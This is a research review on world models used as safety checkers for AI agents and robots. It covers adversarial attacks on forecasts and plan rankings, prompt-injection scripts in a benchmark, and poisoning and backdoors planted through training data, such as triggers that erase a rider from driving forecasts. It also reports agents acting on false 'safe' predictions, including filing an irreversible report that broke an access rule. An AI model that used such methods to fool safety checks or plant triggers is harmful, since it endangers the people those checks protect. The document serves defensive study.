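In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can solve the halting problem, which is to decide, for every possible program, whether that program will eventually stop. Imgrund and colleagues point out that a world model that could predict the running time of any program would solve this problem, so no such model can exist.

A runtime checker usually needs to determine something easier, such as whether a command will finish within 30 seconds. Running the command for 30 seconds gives the answer, but for some programs no method is much faster, so the predictions of a world model that uses less computation than the program will sometimes be guesses. The practical obstacle is therefore the computation needed for a reliable answer, rather than strict impossibility.

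*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) applies similar reasoning to safety. Suppose that a checker f always finishes and labels every agent either safe or unsafe. One can then construct an agent that runs f on its own description. The agent makes a forbidden request if f labels it safe and only harmless requests if f labels it unsafe, so either label is wrong.

This proves that every such checker errs on at least one agent, but not that it errs often or that false permits are unavoidable. A checker that labels the awkward agent unsafe is also wrong, but its mistake is to block something harmless. In principle a checker can avoid false permits by blocking whatever it cannot establish as safe, though it would also block a lot of useful work. The paper also contains an argument that restricting the checker to a small collection of agents doesn't help, because deciding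 which agents belong in the collection is just as hard. That seems too pessimistic when developers define the collection themselves, for example by allowing only a short list of commands that always finish.

### Seven hundred scripts

Imgrund and colleagues built the AgentWorld-Robust benchmark to measure how often the models fail. A free language model wrote 700 short scripts, 100 for each cause. The researchers ran every script in a sandbox with limits of 30 seconds and 512 megabytes of memory. They then asked Code World Model and the smaller version of Qwen-AgentWorld to predict the text on the screen and the exit code, a number that indicates whether a program succeeded or failed. A prediction counted as correct only if it matched the actual result exactly, except that an empty output also counted as correct for a script that ran out of time.

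| Cause | Exit code, Qwen-AgentWorld | Exit code, Code World Model | Output, Qwen-AgentWorld | Output, Code World Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running time | 72% | 56% | 48% | 31% |
| Non-determinism | 94% | 92% | 31% | 9% |
| Missing knowledge | 95% | 85% | 41% | 9% |
| External environment | 87% | 93% | 5% | 11% |
| Very long output | 87% | 26% | 25% | 16% |
| Misleading patterns | 100% | 90% | 91% | 31% |
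| Prompt injection | 100% | 99% | 96% | 55% |
| All scripts | 91% | 77% | 48% | 23% |

The exit-code scores are less impressive than they look because most of the scripts succeeded. Of the 700, 612 finished cleanly, so a rule that always predicted success would have scored about 87 per cent. That is higher than Code World Model's score and nearly as high as Qwen-AgentWorld's. The other 88 scripts ended in an error or exceeded a limit. Qwen-AgentWorld predicted the right exit code for about 41 of them and Code World Model for about two. Imgrund and colleagues conclude that both models are biased towards predicting success. This is the worst bias for a checker to have, because it leads the checker to approve scripts that will fail.

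Both models' predictions of running time were also too optimistic. In a further test with a one-hour limit, both underestimated it in 95 per cent of cases. Code World Model predicted less than a second for 90 per cent of the scripts and Qwen-AgentWorld for 19 per cent, although 21 per cent of the scripts did not finish within the hour. Only 75 of the full set of 700 scripts had exceeded a limit in the main test, so the timing results probably apply just to the scripts about running time.

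### What the scores do and don't measure

Scoring by exact match understates how well the models would work as checkers. No predictor can name the winner of a random race except by luck, and in most races the winner doesn't matter. Imgrund and colleagues also report that attackers can cause mispredictions with a success rate of up to 95 per cent. That figure corresponds to Qwen-AgentWorld's 5 per cent output accuracy on the external environment, and it counts every predicted text that differed from the real one, whether or not the difference could have hidden harm.

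In other respects, exact matching is too lenient, because a successful deletion usually prints nothing. In the example of the unset variable, the screen and the exit code could be identical whether the command removed old build files or the system's essential programs. A test that scored only these would then count the prediction as correct in either case. A checker has to predict changes that the terminal never displays, and the benchmark does not measure whether it can.

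The evidence also covers only the models. Imgrund and colleagues deliberately published no end-to-end attack, so nobody in the study tricked a working agent into running a harmful command. An attacker would have to find a suitable misprediction, attach something harmful to it and get the result past the language model and any other safeguards. The scripts are deliberately hard, so the scores don't measure how often predictions about ordinary commands would be wrong. But an attacker can try many scripts and needs only one to succeed.

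Qwen-AgentWorld produced the right output for 96 per cent of the prompt injection scripts, which suggests that training a model to simulate programs can make it less likely to follow stray instructions. Code World Model did so for 55 per cent. Its lower score may be partly due to the prompt, because it has no official prompt for terminals and the researchers used Qwen-AgentWorld's. They did not test the larger version of Qwen-AgentWorld, which might make fewer errors from the fixable causes.

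The study gives good reason not to approve untrusted scripts based on a predicted screen. It doesn't give a false-permit rate, because it includes no approval decisions or labels for harm.

### Attacks on the cost of checking

If a checker underestimates a job's running time and approves it as brief, the job keeps using the real server's processor or memory until something stops it. This may deny service to everyone else.

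An attacker can also target the simulation itself, using a script that costs almost nothing to run but can be expensive to simulate. To predict the output of a script that prints one word a million times, a world model has to generate the word a million times. Qwen-AgentWorld produced it 18,380 times and never reached an exit code, while Code World Model timed out. The operator pays for every token the world model generates, and again when the agent reads the result.

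Antivirus software has long faced a similar attack from "zip bombs", small compressed files that expand to an enormous size when a scanner opens them. Limiting output reduces the resources used in both cases, but the developer must still decide what the checker does when a simulation ends without a result. Approving the command would let an attacker bypass the check by making the simulation exceed the limit, while refusing it would let an attacker delay legitimate work. Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults supports refusing the command.

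Checking an agent's actions can use many more tokens even when nobody attacks the checker. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, compared agents with and without a checker that had to approve their actions. The checker raised average use from about 135,000 to 850,000 tokens per task in digital workflows, and from about 45,000 to 141,000 in simulated household chores.

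### Robots with a predictive safety check

A robot's control policy can propose a short movement. Before the motors start, a separate world model can predict the next few seconds, and a gate lets the movement proceed if the world model predicts no safety violation. Liu and colleagues point out that an attacker can target the world model without defeating the policy.

In their scenario, someone places a specially designed sticker near a glass door. The policy proposes moving towards an object along a path that runs into the door. Because of the sticker, the safety model's description of the scene contains no obstacle. The model therefore predicts three seconds without a collision, and the gate approves the movement. Liu and colleagues call this the observation channel. Variations on the scenario can illustrate the other three channels they identify.

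In the dynamics channel, the model represents the door but gets the motion wrong. The floor might be more slippery than any in the training data, so the robot slides past the point where the model predicted it would stop. An attacker could cause this by choosing the surface or the load, without altering any software.

The constraint channel concerns the rules. The model might correctly predict that the robot will touch the door but classify the contact as acceptable because it processes a printed notice as an instruction. The last channel is uncertainty. Glare on the glass might make the scene unlike anything in training. A well-calibrated model would then report low confidence, which could trigger a stop, whereas an overconfident model would allow the robot to continue.

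The glass door is hypothetical, and much of the support for the four channels comes from attacks on related technologies such as cameras and laser sensors. *When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) provides more direct evidence, although it doesn't involve an attacker. It studies safety filters that estimate, for each predicted state, how close the robot would come to failure even if it took the safest available actions from then on. The filter takes over when this value falls below a threshold. Because the filter learns these values inside a world model, it inherits the model's errors.

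In one simulation, Cao and Bansal trained a world model on 1,500 car trips, then added a slippery area that made the car move 1.5 times as fast. The existing filters intervened too late and the car crashed. One filter compares the predictions of several models and treats disagreement as a warning sign, but the models barely disagreed because they were all wrong in the same way. In Liu and colleagues' terms, this was a failure of both dynamics and uncertainty.

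Cao and Bansal also carried out 480 runs on a real robot arm that had to throw a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. They replayed recorded throws and counted how many failing throws each filter rescued. When the camera images were out of date, the best existing filter rescued half as many as a new filter that compares each prediction with the next observation. A fairly modest change in conditions was thus enough to make a checker give wrong results with high confidence. This does not show that an attacker could reliably produce such a change. The results fit the recommendation in *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* (2026) that world-model outputs should inform safety checks but remain separate from the mechanism that enforces the limits.

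### Why task success hides false permits

The chance that an unsafe action gets through is a product of two quantities:

P(unsafe action runs) = P(agent proposes it) × P(checker approves it, given that it is unsafe)

The last term is the false-permit rate. Suppose a policy proposes one unsafe action in every 100, and the checker approves one in 20 of the unsafe actions. Then one action in 2,000 is both unsafe and approved. If the same sticker misleads the policy and the checker, both terms rise and most of the protection disappears.

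A task-success score can hide unsafe actions, because a robot that delivers a cup after nearly hitting someone has still completed the task. Liu and colleagues therefore want researchers to report separately how often robots carry out unsafe actions that the checker predicted to be safe. This requires a record of the predicted risk, the decision and the real outcome for each action. In July 2026, they wrote that no public benchmark provided such records.

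Hu and colleagues have since measured something close to it for web agents, though only offline. Each of the 3,000 test cases in their benchmark, SafeWebWorld, contains a goal, a security policy, a web page and a proposed action. The model must predict the result and choose whether to execute the action, ask for clarification or block it. Executing would be wrong in 2,400 cases, and the three versions of a world model called WebWorld chose to execute in 3.3 to 7.0 per cent of these. On a smaller set of 300 cases, 240 of them unsafe, the rates were 11.3 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.6, 12.9 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and 4.2 per cent for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. That comparison is rough because the researchers did not run the three commercial models in the same way.

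Human judges found 86.1 per cent of 3,000 predictions from ten open models plausible, so these errors did not come mainly from implausible predictions. But on the unsafe cases, those models identified only 23 to 38 per cent of the evidence that should have determined the decision.

A low false-permit rate can be misleading too. A world model called WebSynthesis executed only 0.08 per cent of the unsafe actions, but it never asked for clarification in the cases that called for it, and blocked almost all of them instead. A checker that blocked everything would have a false-permit rate of zero and be useless, so the rate means little without a measure of how much legitimate work gets done.

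Zhao and colleagues tested checkers while agents carried out tasks. In the digital workflows, a checker that could block actions improved the safety scores of all four models by 2.7 to 10 points out of 100. In the household simulation, the share of tasks completed with confirmed safety rose from 20 to 33 per cent for Gemini 3.7 Flash but fell for the other three models.

They then reversed the checker's verdicts for one model, Qwen3.5-27B, so that it approved what it had judged risky and blocked what it had judged safe. Task completion fell from 82.4 to 13.7. The agent achieved so little that it appeared safer, and its safety score rose from 85.1 to 90.1.

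Replacing the prediction with a trial run in a sandbox did not reliably solve the problem either. It raised Gemini 3.7 Flash's safety score from 72.2 to 82.4, but Qwen3.5-27B's score fell slightly, to 84.7. A trial run shows what one action does, but later actions can still be unsafe.

Some agents also used a forecast as reassurance. In one run, an agent prepared a compliance report, then consulted the world model because filing the report could not be undone. The model predicted zero risk and the agent filed the report, but the benchmark recorded a violation of an access rule.

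In another run, the checker gave a false permit to an action it had first blocked. An agent in a simulated kitchen had to pour water from a kettle into a mug beside a live power strip. The checker blocked the pour and recommended switching the strip off, but the simulation did not allow that. When the agent proposed pouring again, the world model's output still listed the strip as live but gave the action a risk score of 0.45, below the threshold of 0.7. The checker approved the pour, which failed the benchmark's safety test. The world model had identified the hazard, so a more accurate prediction of the scene would not have prevented this false permit.

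## Attacks on the current state and on imagined futures

A sticker like the one beside the glass door changes only the camera image, yet it can make an intact world model produce a false forecast. Attacks of this kind began with image classifiers. In the 2010s, researchers found that tiny, carefully calculated changes to the pixels of a picture could make a classifier mistake one object for another. They usually limit the attacker with the condition

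‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

where δ is the change to the image. It means that no pixel value may change by more than ε. An attacker who has the model's weights can calculate which changes would do the most damage (a white-box attack). An attacker without them has to try variations and watch the output (a black-box attack).

A classifier's error ends with a wrong label, but in a system that plans with a world model it can travel further:

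altered image → latent state → predicted futures → scores of plans → action

The disturbance can grow or fade at each arrow. Liu and colleagues call its growth along this path "rollout-to-execution amplification". The latent state also passes from one time step to the next, so a disturbance can outlast the image that caused it.

### When an error changes the decision

A prediction error is decision-critical if it changes which plan is feasible, preferred or chosen. The error's visual size is a poor guide to whether it is decision-critical. For example, a robot might compare two routes around a table and take the one with the better predicted score.

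| Prediction | Cost of left route | Cost of right route | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 10.0 | 10.2 | Left |
| Whole video 40 per cent too dark | 13.0 | 13.2 | Left |
| Glass door 2 cm out of place | 10.0 | 9.9 | Right |

The dark video is wrong in nearly every pixel, but the robot still goes left because the error penalizes both directions equally. The misplaced door sends the robot right, even though that video is almost perfect.

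More generally, suppose the best plan leads the next best by a margin m, and an error shifts the cost of each plan by at most e. The choice cannot change if

2e < m

The factor of two covers the worst case, in which the error makes the best plan look worse and another plan look better. Accidental errors often push both costs the same way, as the darkness did, but an attacker will look for the worst case. Feasibility can also depend on small differences. If a rule forbids passing within 5 centimetres of glass, a predicted clearance of 5.1 centimetres instead of 4.9 lets the planner accept a plan it should have excluded, and a runtime checker that uses the same prediction may issue a false permit.

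Repeated search can increase the effect of such an error. The planner in *When the World Lies* (2026), a study of backdoored models, simulates a batch of action sequences, keeps the best-scoring ones, samples new sequences near them and repeats. If a group of bad plans scores well in the first round, later rounds will probably contain more plans like them.

### How long one bad observation lasts

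Parmar proposes a measure of how strongly a world model carries a disturbance forward, the trajectory amplification ratio:

A_k = (error at step k with recurrent state) / (error at step k without it)

The ratio A_k compares the remaining effect of an earlier change with the effect of a new one. The numerator is how far the latent state has moved k steps after an attacker alters only the first observation. The denominator is the shift in a model without memory that receives an equally large change at step k itself. Parmar calls an attack "trajectory-persistent" if A_k is much greater than 1 for k above 1.

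The headline result, 2.26, is for k = 1. The later values look very different:

| Step k | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A_k | 2.26 | 1.01 | 0.021 | 0.000126 |

By the second step the old disturbance has no more effect than a fresh one would, and by the tenth it has practically gone. The attack therefore does not meet Parmar's own definition of persistence. Parmar reasonably argues that the early steps are the ones that matter for planning, but the measured harm was slight. The attack lowered total reward over 30 steps by 0.0009 from about −0.506, a drop of less than 0.2 per cent.

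The experiment also differs greatly from a working system. Parmar gave a small recurrent network random weights and describes no training on an environment, so the result mostly reflects how that type of network passes numbers forward. In the variant with random components, the first-step ratio was only 0.65, but the disturbance faded more slowly, with ratios still between 0.02 and 0.08 at step 15. A test version of DreamerV3, a well-known world-model agent, had a first-step ratio of only 0.026 on synthetic images.

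Parmar also tried adversarial fine-tuning (further training on deliberately disturbed inputs), which lowered the recurrent network's first-step ratio by 59.5 per cent, from 2.26 to 0.92. The reductions at steps five and ten were larger, at 89.3 and 85.2 per cent, but the ratios at those steps were already very small. Nearly all of this evidence is at the model level.

Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *ARB4WM*, provide better evidence because their agents had learned their tasks and acted on what they perceived. They attacked the camera images of four agents from the Dreamer family on 20 simulated tasks, ranging from pressing a button to balancing a pole. The attacks were white-box. In a timing test on four of the tasks, the score was average performance over several attack strengths, with 1 as a perfect result. These are the scores for R2-Dreamer, the most robust of the agents, under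 an attack designed to push its latent state off course:

| Frames altered | Score |
|---|---|
| All | 0.540 |
| First half of the run | 0.720 |
| Second half of the run | 0.776 |
| Every second frame | 0.762 |
| Every fourth frame | 0.953 |

Random noise in every fourth frame gave 0.954, so three clean frames between attacks removed almost all of the extra harm. That fits the rapid fading in Parmar's network.

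Attacks in the first half of a run did more harm than attacks in the second. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to errors that remain in the recurrent state, but a simpler explanation may be that a simulated walker that falls early stays on the ground for the rest of the run, even if its latent state becomes accurate again. A_k does not measure this kind of persistence because the disturbance in Parmar's experiment has no effect on later observations.

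The benchmark also tests the idea that the latent state is an especially weak point. Zhang and colleagues compared five aims for an attack across 80 pairings of agent and task. Making the agent undervalue its situation did the most damage in 32 pairings, making its choice of action more random in 28, and shifting its actions directly in 12. Pushing the latent state off course and making it disagree with the model's own prediction of it each did the most damage in only four.

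The most damaging attacks targeted the agent's policy and its estimates of value. These aims depend least on a world model, because agents without one also have policies and value estimates. This suggests that much of the risk comes from the familiar weakness of neural networks that process images. The latent state is still not safe, because an altered image has to pass through it to reach the policy. The evidence is at the behaviour level, in simulation.

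### Spoiled futures and false ones

An attacker can degrade a predicted future until it is useless, or keep it convincing and change what happens in it. *BadWorld* (Shen, Cui and Yang, 2026) does the former to two models that turn a single picture into a video that a user can steer, for example by moving the camera. The attacker alters the picture without knowing how the user will steer and has no correct future to compare with, so BadWorld targets the process that generates the video. The models start from random noise and remove it in stages, and the altered picture makes them remove too little in the early stages. Each stretch of video builds on the last, so the damage accumulates.

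Shen and colleagues altered 100 pictures for each model and generated three videos from each picture. For the Astra model, the attack lowered a standard image-quality score from 0.690 to 0.513, while comparable random noise lowered it only to 0.680. The attack also raised a measure of geometric inconsistency between frames from 0.151 to 0.264. When they optimised the attack against the camera paths that resisted it best, this measure reached only 0.265.

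This is evidence about the model only, since no planner used the videos. Like the dark video in the table of routes, a grey, half-formed forecast may affect every plan in much the same way. It seems more likely to stop a system from working than to steer it towards a particular mistake, and a person watching would notice. Shen and colleagues suggest a benign use, in which people treat their own pictures so that nobody else can animate them.

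In *When World Models Dream Wrong*, Guo, Liang and colleagues (2026) tried to produce convincing but false futures. Driving world models often take as inputs a detailed road map and 3D boxes marking the positions of vehicles and other objects. Their white-box attack, PhysCond-WMA, disturbs the model's internal encoding of both inputs. In one example, a green traffic light becomes red, and in another, a vehicle disappears.

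Volunteers with driving experience scored the videos for unrecognisable objects, impossible motion and inappropriate driving. They judged that 55 per cent of targeted attacks on a model called DriveDreamer2 succeeded. When OpenAI's GPT-5 scored the videos by the same criteria, the figure was 30 per cent. Guo and colleagues give no corresponding score for videos without an attack. Driving world models also make mistakes when they are not under attack, so the attacks may not have caused every fault the volunteers found.

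Guo and colleagues also measured the effect on planning with an older model, DriveDreamer. The average error in the planned path over the next three seconds rose from 0.29 to 0.33 metres, and the collision rate rose from 0.15 to 0.19 per cent. They describe this as a deterioration of about 20 per cent, which is fair in relative terms, but the absolute changes are four centimetres and 0.04 percentage points. The test was open-loop, meaning it compared planned paths with recorded driving and no car followed them, so it is evidence of an effect on planning but only weak evidence of danger on the road.

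Spoiling a forecast is easier than steering it. In *Attacking the Trusted Imagination*, Chen, Ji and Guo (2026) suggest that this is because an attacker can ruin a forecast by pushing it in almost any direction, while steering it means reaching one particular future among those that are plausible under the model. They studied LingBot-VA, a robot model that generates a short future before it acts. Their calculated disturbances moved this future up to 60 times as far from the original as random noise did. When they tried to turn the forecast into a different scene, they moved it only about a fifth of the way to the target. The decoded video still showed the original scene, and it failed an automatic check for the target scene in all eight attempts.

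The same reasoning suggests a way to detect corrupted forecasts, because they are unnatural by the standards of the model that produced them. A detector built on this idea perfectly separated clean forecasts from attacked ones under all but the weakest attack. When the attacker tried to evade the detector, the measured corruption fell from 0.279 to 0.064.

This result is encouraging for large errors but less so for small ones that change a decision. The attacker in this test tried to move the forecast as far as possible, and by that measure a glass door two centimetres out of place would be a tiny error. A detector could therefore catch every ruined video and still miss the error that changes the robot's route.

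### Changing the order of plans

*TRAP* (Duan, Zhang and Luo, 2026) attacks the ranking of plans directly. The paper observes that only a few imagined futures score well enough to affect what an agent does. Lowering every score equally would leave the order unchanged, and so would spoiling a plan that already ranked near the bottom. The attack uses a small image patch designed to lower the scores that matter most. Its formula follows this idea loosely, since it selects the highest-scoring steps within each imagined future rather than the highest-scoring futures.

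"Adversarial patch", the usual term in image recognition, describes TRAP better than "backdoor", because the attacker does not alter the training data or the parameters. Duan and colleagues call it a backdoor because the patch works as a trigger.

They tested it on DreamerV3 and on TD-MPC2, an agent that plans with its world model at every step. Two of the simulated tasks appear in both sets of results, which give the average loss of reward:

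| Agent and task | Random patch | TRAP |
|---|---|---|
| TD-MPC2, running cheetah | 9.3% | 98.4% |
| TD-MPC2, walking | 1.9% | 92.4% |
| DreamerV3, running cheetah | −0.4% | 22.8% |
| DreamerV3, walking | −0.2% | 18.5% |

The gap between the agents fits how they use their world models. DreamerV3 trains a policy on imagined futures, but at run time the policy chooses actions directly from the latent state, so there is no list of plans for the patch to reorder. TRAP must harm it some other way, presumably by distorting the latent state. The agents differ in other ways too, so the comparison can't prove that planning makes an agent more vulnerable. On four Atari games, a random patch already removed at least 90 per cent of DreamerV3's reward, so those results provide little evidence about ranking.

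Duan and colleagues also found that the patch changed the ranking of many imagined futures. When they removed the ranking objective from the attack, it almost stopped working. This is good evidence that an attack designed around plan scores can cause severe failures in simulated behaviour, but weaker evidence that the new ranking caused them, because the patch also changed the latent state and every prediction that followed from it.

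A test by Chen and colleagues comes closer to isolating the cause. They added a planner to a robot system called LaDi-WM. Every five steps, the planner predicted the results of four candidate actions and chose the best. In 20 simulated runs of one task, a very small disturbance to the camera image cut the success rate from 55 to 5 per cent, while random noise of the same strength did not lower it.

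They then used a stronger disturbance and showed it to only one part of the system at a time. When only the planner's scoring stage received the altured image, the robot succeeded in 60 per cent of runs, about the same as without an attack. When only the movement stage received it, the robot never succeeded. The false ranking therefore did not cause the robot's failures in this system. The movement stage uses the image directly and also refines its action with an imagined future, and the experiment could not show how much each contributed to the failures.

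The planner chose among only four candidates, which may have been too similar for a bad choice to matter much. TD-MPC2 has not been run in the same test and might give a different result. For now, the argument that ranking is the decisive weakness rests mainly on TRAP's design.

### Actions that part from the forecast

A supervisor who approves a robot's predicted future is relying on the movement to match it. Li, Yang and Wang (2026), in *BadWAM*, tried to break that match in world-action models. Their attack searches for a small change to the camera image that makes the following quantity as large as possible:

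D_act − λ D_img

D_act is the distance between the actions with and without the attack, and D_img is the same distance for the predicted futures. When λ is zero, the attack is optimized only to disrupt the actions. A larger λ puts more weight on keeping the predicted futures unchanged.

The main test used 40 simulated manipulation tasks with 20 trials each. One controller had learned from video prediction but produced no forecast at run time, and its success rate fell from 96.5 to 43.1 per cent. Two others did produce forecasts:

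| Condition | Predicts future and action jointly | Predicts future first, then action |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 98.1% | 98.4% |
| Random noise | 71.0% | 75.2% |
| Attack on actions only | 61.5% | 66.1% |
| Attack that also preserves the forecast | 63.0% | 67.0% |

These effects on behaviour are large, but random noise accounts for most of them. Noise alone lowered the joint model's success rate by 27 points, and the attack that preserves the forecast lowered it by 8 more. On a second set of 50 tasks, that attack lowered the joint model's success rate only from 93.3 to 87.0 per cent.

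The evidence that the predicted futures still looked normal is weaker. In a comparison of attacks with similar strength, the one that preserved the forecast reduced the average shift in the predicted future from 14.01 to 13.04, or about 7 per cent. The shift was smaller in 39 of the 40 tasks, but most of it remained. Li and colleagues show that an attacker can give up a little strength to preserve the forecast slightly better. They did not ask a person or an automatic monitor to judge the futures, so it is still unknown whether the result would get past a real safety check.

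LingBot-VA shows the opposite pattern, in which the forecast is badly corrupted but behaviour barely changes. Chen and colleagues attacked its imagined future with a far larger disturbance than the one that defeated LaDi-WM, and its success rate fell only from 97.8 to 96.6 per cent, with at least 143 simulated runs across ten tasks in each condition. The model uses the imagined future to produce actions, but the forecast has little influence in practice, and each new camera image lets the model correct earlier errors.

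The same model became more vulnerable when Chen and colleagues added a safety gate that checked the model's forecast and could stop the robot. Under attack, the share of runs that both passed the gate and succeeded fell by 18 to 39 percentage points, depending on how strict the gate was. The robot could still do the task, but the gate stopped it because the forecast looked wrong. A corrupted forecast can therefore have a large effect or almost none on the same robot, depending on which other components rely on it.

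### What an attacker would need

Most of these attacks require extensive access to the target model. ARB4WM, TRAP, PhysCond-WMA and the attacks on LingBot-VA and LaDi-WM all need its weights. This is realistic for robots that run open models, whose weights anyone can download, but not for others.

BadWAM doesn't require access to the model's weights, but the attacker has to intercept the camera feed, query the model 17 times before each new plan and replace the image before the robot acts on it. In the researchers' unoptimised version, the search took between about 3 and 31 seconds per plan, depending on the number of queries. That delay is workable in simulation but usually too long for a moving robot. Attackers could avoid some of these steps by preparing the image on a similar model. Disturbances transferred in this way were only 2.0 to 4.7 points less effective than direct ones, and still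 about 4 to 7 points more harmful than random noise.

Someone who controls a camera feed also has simpler options, such as replaying old footage of an empty corridor. A tiny, calculated change has the advantage that a person watching the feed would probably not notice it. Protecting the connection between the camera and the computer, a traditional remedy for spoofing, would stop both attacks.

A printed patch or sticker would get around that protection, since it changes the scene itself. TRAP comes closest because its patch stays the same from frame to frame, but Duan and colleagues added it digitally. A printed version would also have to work from different distances and angles, and under different lighting. Li and colleagues explicitly do not claim that their disturbances would work as physical patterns. They did not test BadWAM on real robots because they could not predict how violently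 a robot might move.

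## World models poisoned during training

Poisoning changes what a world model has learned, whereas an altered camera image leaves the model itself intact. The maintenance agent's world model, for example, learned what commands do from recordings of terminal sessions. If an attacker edits enough of those recordings to show every service still running after a harmful deletion, the model may learn that such deletions are safe. It will then make the same false prediction on servers the attacker has never touched.

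### False lessons about cause and effect

Much of the early research on poisoning concerned classifiers. A classifier learns from pairs, such as a picture and the label "cat", and an attacker who tampers with the pairs can make it give wrong labels. A world model learns from transitions (s, a, s′), which record the state before an action, the action, and the state that followed. In a simple case, training reduces the total over all transitions of

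‖s′ − P(s, a)‖²

where P(s, a) is the state that the model predicts. An attacker who replaces s′ changes what the model believes the action causes. Liu and colleagues give the examples of a dangerous lane change that appears to cost little and an object that appears safe to grip in an unsafe way.

Errors planted in a world model have no effect until a planner or policy relies on them, which makes the attacker's job harder. Hu, Sun and Zheng (2026) point out in *Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning* that the attacker can only influence the agent's actions indirectly, by finding false dynamics that lead its planner to choose badly. There may be no such dynamics close enough to the real ones to escape notice.

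The false lesson may remain in a world model that a developer updates with altered records, in a policy trained in a corrupted simulation, or in a finished model that its supplier sabotaged before delivery. The developer would have to replace whichever of these contains it, since deleting the altered records doesn't remove what a network has already learned from them.

### A world model that adapts to altered records

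Hu, Sun and Zheng's attack, SWAAP, targets a developer who trains a world model on a large general dataset and then fine-tunes it (trains it further) on recordings from robots in use. In the main tests, the attacker could alter only the recorded next state, and only in a tenth of the new transitions.

The attacker first searches for a harmful target model, one whose predictions stay close to the truth but lead the planner to poor choices. The attacker cannot install this model, so they use gradient matching to make the developer's own training produce something like it.

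Training adjusts a network's parameters in small steps, and a quantity called the gradient determines the direction of each step. The attacker works out which gradient would carry the clean model towards the harmful one. They then adjust the false records until the dataset as a whole produces a gradient in nearly the same direction. The measure of success is

cos(G_poisoned, G_target)

which equals 1 when the two gradients point the same way. Each record can be only slightly wrong because the errors all push in one direction. The attack also keeps the size of each error close to the clean model's ordinary prediction error, so that the false records don't stand out.

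The main victim was TD-MPC2, the agent that plans with its world model at every step. It had learned from a million clean transitions and then received 5,000 more, of which 500 were false. Its average score fell on all 12 simulated tasks, by between 4 and 25 per cent, with a median of about 11 per cent. These are four of the tasks:

| Task | No attack | Random target | SWAAP | Harmful model installed directly |
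|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running dog | 637 | 607 | 478 | 270 |
| Walking humanoid | 868 | 826 | 775 | 307 |
| Running cheetah | 838 | 830 | 806 | 389 |
| Pushing an object | 1,784 | 1,476 | 1,641 | 1,464 |

In the "random target" column, the attacker aimed at randomly disturbed dynamics instead of carefully chosen ones. This did less damage than SWAAP on 10 of the 12 tasks, but more on pushing and on stacking cubes. The last column shows that much of the possible harm usually disappears when the attacker can act only through the data.

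These settings put stealth first. With a less cautious setting, the humanoid's score fell from 866 to 521, although it varied enormously between episodes. Adding 20,000 clean transitions raised it to 679. When the developer tried discarding the worst-fitting fifth of the records as a defence, the score dropped from 521 to 183. Hu and colleagues suspect that the false records caused the filter to discard genuine ones.

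They also attacked DINO-WM, a world model that plans from images, and altered 15 per cent of its new data. Its success rate at pushing a block into place fell from 92 to 77 per cent. All of these tests were run in simulation, and the agents became generally worse at their tasks without learning any particular dangerous act. In most of the tests, the false "next states" were latent states. A robot's log may hold camera images instead, so an attacker might have to find an image that the encoder turns into the right numbers.

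### A rider missing from the forecast

Altered records can also contain a trigger, so that the model makes the false prediction only when the attacker wants it to. Shuai, Xie and Zeng (2026), in *BadDreamer*, tried this on VaViM, an openly available model that takes four frames of driving video and predicts the next four. They added an oncoming delivery rider in yellow to the first four frames of some clips and left the next four unedited. Because the rider is missing from those later frames, the model learns that such riders vanish.

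A second network, VaVAM, plans the car's path from VaViM's internal representation. Shuai and colleagues trained it only on clean paths. They poisoned 5 per cent of the video clips that VaViM learned from during fine-tuning, then tested the pair on scenes with the rider in all four input frames:

| Result | Clean model | Poisoned model |
|---|---|---|
| Rider missing from all four predicted frames | 18.8% | 92.5% |
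| Planned path continues when the car should slow or stop | 17.5% | 90.3% |
| Both | 12.5% | 86.2% |

The middle row matters most because it shows the error passing into a planner whose own training data was sound. Even without an attack, the clean model lost the rider in nearly a fifth of cases.

The backdoor was less selective than its design suggests. The poisoned model also erased a rider in blue in 34.2 per cent of cases and a yellow bicycle in 39.9 per cent. These errors endanger road users the attacker did not target, but they give a tester a better chance of noticing that something is wrong.

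Shuai and colleagues used an open-loop evaluation and did not measure collisions, so their results are evidence only about planning. They also do not state how many test scenes the percentages are based on. A real car would replan as the rider came closer, and it might have a radar or an emergency brake that doesn't depend on the forecast.

### A policy that practises in a corrupted simulation

Collecting robot data is slow and expensive, so developers increasingly use world models to generate extra training data from a small number of real recordings. *Targeting World Models to Compromise Robot Learning Pipelines* (Rathbun, Agha and colleagues, 2026) examines how this synthetic data could be poisoned. In the paper's scenario, an attacker sells recordings of people operating robots by remote control. Each recording shows safe behaviour, and a policy trained directly on it would also be safe.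 The attacker alters only the video frames, making small changes that take effect when the buyer feeds the frames to a world model.

In one version of the attack, the world model predicts what follows from each action. From frames that show a trigger object, it predicts a sensible future if the policy takes the attacker's chosen action and a useless one if the policy does anything else. Because only the chosen action works when the object is in view, a policy trained by trial and error learns to take it. The attacker never alters the rewards or the training software.

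Rathbun and colleagues trained policies inside DINO-WM on a simple navigation task and altered 5 per cent of the starting states. They then tested the policies in the task's original simulator. When the trigger was in view, the poisoned policies chose the attacker's action much more often than cleanly trained policies did, and in one example the agent ran into a corner. Without the trigger, the poisoned policies did the task as well as the cleanly trained ones.

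R2-Dreamer, the most robust of the Dreamer agents under image attacks, was harder to exploit. It kept producing believable futures even from an image of pure noise. To exploit it, Rathbun and colleagues had to alter 25 per cent of the starting states and also attack the model's estimates of value. The average gap between the policy's action and the attacker's then fell from 0.49 to 0.08 on a task of swinging up a pole on a cart, and from 1.41 to 0.51 on a reaching task.

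The other version targets world models that generate video from a written request. A user might ask for a video of a robot putting a toy train in a gift box, and the altered frame would make the model show it packing a bomb instead. Rathbun and colleagues tested nine dangerous objects on NVIDIA's Cosmos-Predict 2.5, with 20 videos for each. On average, the attack succeeded in 42 per cent of videos when the request was vague and the camera angle unfamiliar, and in 4 per cent when the request was specific and the angle familiar. Specific requests are therefore a partial defence, but the seller of the recordings chooses the camera angle.

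This second version is evidence only about the model, because Rathbun and colleagues trained no robot policy on the videos. The videos contained impossible grips and objects that appeared from nowhere, and the software meant to infer the robot's movements from them failed on the new scenes. The researchers also made fairly large changes to the frames and expect later attacks to be less visible.

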